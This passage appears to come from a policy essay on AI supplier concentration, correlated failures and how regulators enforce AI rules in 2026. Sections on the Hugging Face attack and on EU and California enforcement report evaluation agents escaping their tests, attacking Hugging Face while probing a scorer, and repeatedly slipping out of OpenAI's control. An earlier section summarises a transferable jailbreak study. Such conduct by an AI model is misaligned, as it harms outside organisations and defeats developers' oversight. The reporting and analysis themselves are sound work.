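OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor had limited force because Cursor had other suppliers. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that users could still have reached those models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Cursor users who chose Claude. A tool that relied on OpenAI for 95 percent of its traffic would have had to accept OpenAI's terms or rebuild its product in eleven weeks.

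Nobody lost access in the end. OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that gives the tool, now called Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details. OpenAI has not said why it changed its mind.

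Mutual dependence may have helped. The French site Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a suggestion that SpaceX would like to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX would then supply computing to two companies whose models compete with its own. Such ties discourage sudden cut-offs between large firms, but a small application company has nothing comparable to offer.

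### One shared fault and 100 organisations

Depending on a common supplier is risky even if the supplier is fair. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The table compares independent failures with a single shared fault that stops all 100 organisations.

| Outcome in one year | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
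| Chance that nobody fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The shared component goes more years without trouble, so users may come to think it safer than it is. Even a small amount of sharing creates a danger that organisations will fail together. If each has a 0.9 percent risk of failing from its own faults and a 0.1 percent risk from a common one, the chance that all fail together is about 0.1 percent, many orders of magnitude higher than if their failures were independent.

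Simultaneous failures also take longer to repair. Suppose technicians can restore ten organisations a day. An organisation that fails alone is back within a day. If all 100 fail together, the last ten wait ten days, and the organisations lose 550 days of work in total. The expected loss is then 5.5 organisation-days a year with the shared fault, against about one with independent failures. The shared component would need a yearly failure risk of about 0.18 percent or less, instead of 1 percent, to do no more harm than separate components. Large suppliers may well achieve that because they can afford better engineers, but customers need evidence that they have.

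### Faults that models and services share

Having several model developers reduces the risk of shared failure only if their models fail in different ways. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to develop text that defeats safety training, then tried it on closed models. It worked in up to 84 percent of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 percent on Claude. Developers have since replaced all those models, so the rates are out of date, but they still show that an attack developed on one company's model can sometimes, though not always, work on another's.

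Different models also tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. A bank that uses a model from a second supplier to check the first one's work therefore gets less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

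AI services that run different models can still fail together if they rely on the same network provider. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries about 20 percent of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline and reportedly affected Claude too. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the disruption at about five and a half hours. Customers who paid for both chatbots to have a backup could have lost access to both.

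But simultaneous failure does not prove a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* found that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure further down the stack. If each service were down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year, so a long overlap by chance should be rare. However, demand for all of them peaks during working hours, and users who leave a failed service can overload its rivals, so outages can be linked even when the services share no supplier.

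The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 gives a better idea of the scale of harm. It lasted more than 12 hours and disrupted email, calendars and meetings. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase stopped. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. That is roughly 67 cents to $1.11 for each of Microsoft's 450 million or so paid commercial subscriptions. Uninsured losses would raise that average, but it does not reflect the main problem, which is that police, hospitals and traders all needed substitutes on the same day. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI among the affected customers, so even a leading AI developer depended on the software that failed.

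Attackers cause few of these outages. Haranas attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. One tracker lists 62 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January 2020 and 10 November 2026, 18 of them in 2026. The 2026 rate is more than twice the average for the whole period, though the tracker's records may be more complete for recent incidents.

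### What the attack on Hugging Face exposed

The attack of July 2026 spread between layers, from OpenAI's evaluation of its agents' cyber abilities to Hugging Face, a platform that distributes other developers' models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, the company best placed to contain the agents, discovered four days later that they were probably responsible, according to its own technical report.

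A shared hub for downloads is more dangerous when someone corrupts it than when it fails. An intruder who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could have done so on a larger scale, for instance by altering a popular model. If one in 1,000 of the 200,000 companies on the platform downloaded the altered version before anyone noticed, 200 companies would have it. Hugging Face could remove the file from its own site but not from the companies' systems. Companies that kept an older, checked copy would be safe. They could also keep working if the platform went offline, whereas customers of a cloud service would have to stop as soon as that service did.

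The defence benefited from diversity among models. Because GLM-5.2 was available, Hugging Face did not have to rely on the company whose agents were attacking it. But it could easily obtain models like GLM-5.2 because developers publish so many of them in one place, on Hugging Face's own platform.

### What defenders gain from scale

Scale can spread defences as well as faults. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) uses spam filters as an example. Suppose a fraudster sends a message to one in every 1,000 mailboxes, one recipient in 100 reports it, and a filter needs ten reports to recognise it. An email provider with a million mailboxes receives ten reports and can block further copies, while one with 1,000 mailboxes will probably receive none.

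Small providers can get much of this benefit by pooling their reports instead of merging. But a mistaken entry in a shared list blocks an honest sender at every provider that uses it. Competitors may also hesitate to share. A chatbot company that reports a new way around its safeguards helps everyone, but may embarrass itself and reveal something about how its product works.

Central patching lets one repair protect millions of customers, but it also spreads mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those machines first and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have been affected. Staging an update this way, however, leaves the other 99 percent of machines exposed to attackers during the trial. A few hours' trial is usually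 worth that risk, except when attackers are already using the flaw widely.

### Remedies for price and for security

Competition law mostly judges remedies by their effect on price and quality. In AI, a remedy that lowers prices can also change who is able to refuse service to an attacker, or how far a fault spreads.

| Remedy | Likely effect on price | Possible gain in security | Possible loss in security |
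|---|---|---|---|
| Separating businesses at different layers | Removes the motive for a margin squeeze, but gives up savings from joint design | An intruder in one business has fewer routes into the other | No single firm can quickly repair a fault that spans layers |
| Non-discrimination | Lowers rivals' costs | A supplier cannot cut off defenders for commercial reasons | A supplier may hesitate to refuse a dangerous customer |
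| Interoperability, so that products work with rival suppliers | Makes switching cheaper | Users can leave a failed or compromised supplier | A flaw in the common standard affects everyone |
| Multiple suppliers | Strengthens the buyer's bargaining position, but adds running costs | One failure no longer stops the service | More companies hold data and access that they must protect |

Narechania and Sitaraman recommend the first three, along with public alternatives, and want governments to impose rules in advance instead of relying on antitrust cases. They argue that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia supports their concern about delay, since it has run from one administration into the next while Nvidia kept making acquisitions. Cursor's experience supports them less, because its dispute ended within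 about three months without any regulator. Both companies wanted a deal, and Cursor had alternatives.

In that dispute, a strict non-discrimination rule might have forced OpenAI to provide Astra to a competitor it did not trust. But the rule would be useless if OpenAI could refuse anyone by mentioning security. A better rule would let OpenAI refuse a customer that failed published security conditions, as long as it held its own coding tool to the same conditions. An independent body could inspect the evidence without publishing it.

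Merger conditions can also conflict with security policy. China attached seven conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and kept two of them confidential. In 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law and those conditions. Nvidia said the finding concerned its compliance with American export controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has confirmed that, as a condition of the purchase, the company made a "nonpublic agreement" with China not to transfer critical technology to the United States. It is unclear whether this is one of the confidential conditions. In either case, a government reviewing a merger can acquire influence over a foreign supplier that lasts long after the deal.

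An authority could turn Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face into binding conditions. It could easily check that the platform still accepts rival chips, but equal performance would be much harder to judge. If a model produced 100 words a second on Nvidia's chips and 70 on a competitor's, the gap might come from better hardware or from engineers having spent more time on Nvidia's version. To tell which, the authority would need to see how the platform divides its engineering work. Separate ownership would avoid this continuing supervision, but Hugging Face would lose Nvidia's help with reliability and security, which it may need after just suffering a serious attack.

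### Whether diversity survives above a concentrated layer

Multiple suppliers are the most direct protection against both a refusal and a failure, but their value depends on what they share. Suppose a business can switch between n AI services. Each is down a fraction p of the time for its own reasons, and a common supplier beneath them is down a fraction q of the time. The business has no service for this fraction of the time:

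q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If p is 1 percent and q is 0.1 percent, a business with one service is without AI 1.10 percent of the time. A second service cuts that to 0.11 percent, but a third cuts it only to 0.1001 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common supplier. From then on, the business would gain more from adding one service on a different cloud than from adding ten more on the same one.

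Diversity at one layer therefore still protects against faults and refusals that arise at that layer. Cursor could replace OpenAI's models with Anthropic's even if both ran on the same chips. But having several AI services to choose from gives much less protection if they share a cloud provider that fails, raises its prices for all of them or obeys an order to cut them all off. Buyers can easily overlook this shared dependence because contracts name the AI service but rarely all the suppliers beneath it. Requiring services to disclose their main suppliers would show customers whether a backup is really separate, but it would also show attackers where a single failure would do the most harm. Giving the details only to customers and regulators would reduce that danger.

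The time available to respond also differs by layer. When a cloud or network provider fails, every service on it can stop within minutes. A halt in chip production takes months or years to have its full effect, because existing data centres keep working. A flaw in the design of a widely used chip could cause disruption as suddenly as a cloud outage, because the chips would already be installed. It would affect every model developer using those chips, as well as any public computing centre that had bought them to become independent of private clouds.

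## Enforcement when the regulated are few or many

When many services share one supplier, its failure can make them all fail, but an authority can also find that supplier more easily than hundreds of small ones. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that concentrated industries are easier to regulate because officials have fewer companies to watch, and those companies can better afford to comply and have reputations to protect. The European Union and California have begun to act against leading AI developers, which gives some early evidence on whether concentration makes regulation easier.

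Curl and Rozenshtein asked three questions about enforcement: whether anyone can observe compliance, who enforces the rule, and whether the penalties deter violations. A useful fourth question is whether the regulated parties are within the enforcer's legal reach.

### Audits, fines and the chance of detection

Officials can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. Checking whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises is much harder and requires audits, investigations or whistleblowers.

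Suppose an agency can carry out 50 audits a year. It could audit each of five firms ten times a year, but each of 500 firms only once a decade on average. If it picked 50 of the 500 firms at random each year, about 35 percent of the firms would go a decade without an audit.

If an audit finds an existing breach half the time, a firm in breach has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year if it is one of the 500, and a 99.9 percent chance if it is one of the five, provided its ten audits are independent. In practice, visiting a firm more often doesn't let auditors see more on each visit, so all ten audits may miss the same breach, especially if the company chooses what auditors see.

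In a simple model of deterrence, a company breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If q is the chance of detection, F the fine and G the gain, the rule deters the company when:

q × F > G

If the probability of detection, q, is 10 percent, the fine must be more than ten times the gain to deter a violation. A company that could save $20 million by skipping safety tests would have to face a fine of over $200 million. If detection were almost certain, a fine slightly above $20 million would be enough.

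Courts can also make a company give up the profits of an offence. This alone does not deter unless detection is certain, because the company keeps the gain if it isn't caught and is no worse off than before if it is. If the court adds a fine F to the loss of the gain G, and the chance of detection is q, deterrence requires q × (G + F) > G. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine must still exceed nine times the gain.

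In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Research on crime suggests that detection matters more. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment* quotes his conclusion that the certainty of being caught, rather than the severity of the punishment, deters crime. Curl and Rozenshtein infer that governments may achieve more by investing in monitoring than by raising penalties for AI companies.

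This finding may only partly carry over from street crime to firms. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin gives one explanation for it, which is that people who are caught suffer informal penalties such as the disapproval of others. Companies face something similar when a published case drives away customers. But the studies that found a weak effect of severity looked at sentences that were already long, whereas fines on AI companies may be small compared with what they gain from a breach. A company also has lawyers and accountants who can weigh a fine against a gain more carefully than most burglars do. If the fine is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter a company that cares only about money.

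### The EU's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand information, access models to test them, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In the simple model, a fine of that size would deter breaches worth up to €60 million if the chance of detection were 10 percent.

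Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, and developers of models above the threshold for systemic risk have more. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. So the basic duties apply to at least that many companies, though the stricter ones probably apply to fewer.

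The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance combined, and expects about 40 more posts during 2027. If all 71 worked only on those 30 or so companies, there would be about two officials per company, or 14 each if they covered only the five largest developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

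The European Commission has found it hard to observe the conduct of even two well-known companies. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Because there are few leading developers, the Commission knew whom to ask, but it still depended on them, or on journalists, to find out what had happened.

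An open letter to EU leaders, reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), similarly objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). These tools could reveal breaches that a company's own reports leave out.

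The AI Act's reach is also uncertain. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude those that attacked Hugging Face during a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If so, the Commission could act after such an escape but could not use these rules to make the test safer beforehand.

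### California, New York and the White House accord

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the strictest duties, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to developers that have trained, or are training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by moving its research to a small subsidiary. Probably fewer than ten companies meet both conditions.

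A California State Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators reduced the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Even if detection were certain, a single such penalty could not deter the company in the earlier example from saving $20 million.

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI may have broken this law. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models.

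California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He says the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

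California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If a court instead counted one violation per defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for orders requiring the company to change how it operates. Such orders could matter more than a small penalty, because a company can't just pay and carry on as before.

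New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it provides no evidence about enforcement yet.

The White House accord covers very few companies and is the hardest to enforce, because the government cannot punish a signatory for breaking a voluntary promise. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that on 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google promised President Trump "robust internal controls". Getting only six companies to one meeting was easy.

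| Instrument | Who has the strictest duties | Companies covered | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Over 30 with basic duties, probably fewer with the strictest | AI Office; €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information, then more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
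| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Probably fewer than ten | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | An investigation of OpenAI, then a lawsuit under older laws |
| White House accord | Signatories | Six | No penalty | No enforcement possible |

This record supports part of the claim that concentration makes rules enforceable. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento quickly identified the companies they needed to question, and those companies had offices, customers and money within reach. But neither authority had obtained a full account of the incidents.

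### How a few large companies can weaken enforcement

A regulator of a concentrated industry depends heavily on each company for information. It may have no comparable firm to study if one of five withholds its records, whereas in an industry of 500 similar firms it could still learn a good deal about normal practice from the others. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

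A government may also hesitate to punish a company that its economy depends on. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, so economic dependence does not always prevent enforcement. Such dependence might still discourage a state from seeking a remedy that would do a company lasting damage, such as a long ban on training.

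The European Commission can fine a company or cut off its access to the EU market, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But European businesses rely heavily on American software, so excluding a leading developer would hurt its customers, including those that use its models for defence. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

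The simple model can take this reluctance into account. If r is the chance that an authority imposes the fine after detecting a breach, the rule deters when:

q × r × F > G

Suppose an authority detects 90 percent of breaches among five large firms but is willing to impose the full fine in only one in ten of the cases it detects. A large firm that breaks the rule then has a 9 percent chance of paying the full fine. With 500 small firms, the authority might detect only 5 percent of breaches but punish every one it detects, so a small firm's chance is 5 percent. The authority is 18 times as likely to detect a breach by a large firm, but its reluctance to fine large firms reduces its advantage in deterrence to less than twofold. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator of a few firms needs independence as well as good information.

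Large companies can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. If a weaker rule would save an industry $100 million, each of five equal firms would gain $20 million and could profitably spend millions on lobbying. Each of 500 equal firms would gain only $200,000 and might leave the lobbying to others. This difference in incentives is one mechanism behind Tim Wu's claim that concentrated industries capture their regulators.

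SB 53 became weaker as it passed through the legislature, which is consistent with capture. Besides the lower penalty, the California State Assembly analysis lists an exemption for false statements that a company reasonably made in good faith, and a narrower definition of some reportable incidents. But legislators weaken bills for other reasons too, such as to win votes or fix a badly drafted duty. Establishing capture would require tracing the changes to companies' requests and showing that they served the companies at the public's expense. California's lawsuit against the industry's best-known company is evidence against complete capture, because no state has more to lose if the industry leaves.

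### When activity moves to other providers

Even an independent regulator may fail if the activity it regulates moves elsewhere. A user who finds a regulated chatbot too restrictive can try one from a smaller company or run a foreign open model. The EU can threaten to exclude a foreign company from its market, but this matters less to a developer that earns little in Europe and has already published its weights.

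Suppose a rule halves the harm from the activity it covers, but activity that moves to unregulated providers causes twice its original harm. If a tenth of the activity moves, total harm falls by 35 percent instead of 50. If a third moves, total harm is unchanged, and if more than a third moves, total harm rises.

Legal thresholds help determine how much AI development can move to less regulated firms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers, which spares them costs that could drive them out of the market. But a developer below the revenue threshold, with $400 million, can train the same kind of model as one above it, with $600 million. As training takes less computing power, capable models will also fall below any fixed computing threshold. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but then the same number of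 officials must oversee more firms.

### What still works when there are many actors

When there are too many firms to inspect, an authority can sometimes act through a few companies they depend on, such as chip makers, cloud providers or platforms. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta that day about such apps on their services, so it did not have to find every app maker first.

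Liability lets a court hold a company responsible for harm without a regulator having inspected it first. Victims notice the harm and bring the case, so enforcement does not depend on how many firms an agency can visit. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this suits victims with clear injuries and enough money for lawyers. If a faulty AI product costs each of a million people $20, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over that amount. A state attorney general or a group lawsuit can combine the claims. Liability also fails when nobody can identify the offender, or when the offender is abroad or bankrupt.

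**Incident reporting.** Victims can report an attack even if they do not know who carried it out. Suppose the same tool attacks 50 organisations and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5 percent

A report can warn others even when most victims stay silent. OpenAI, for example, says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the July attack. As with spam, pooled reports reveal a pattern sooner, so one body should receive them. Reports of incidents that did no damage are useful too. SB 53 counts some categories of incident only if they caused harm, so a developer might not have to report a serious failure that it stopped in time.

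Reporting an attack does not stop the attacker by itself, but it helps if defenders can use the warning or investigators can trace the attack to someone they can act against. Companies may not report incidents if they expect to be fined as a result. A law could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that report promptly, while keeping heavy penalties for those that hide incidents.

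Better security helps protect targets even from attackers whom nobody can identify or punish. Requiring it means that the authority has to supervise the targets. A government that requires hospitals to install updates has thousands of organisations to check, but it knows where they are, and they have their own reasons to want protection. Many will need money and technical help more than the threat of a fine.

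OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki defend this approach in an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times. They compare society's resilience to AI with road safety, which improved through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. The California Attorney General objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from companies' unsafe experiments. This objection is strongest when the company that created the danger is known and within the courts' reach, as OpenAI is. When an anonymous attacker uses a downloaded model, no court can make the attacker pay, so the targets or taxpayers bear the cost of defence.
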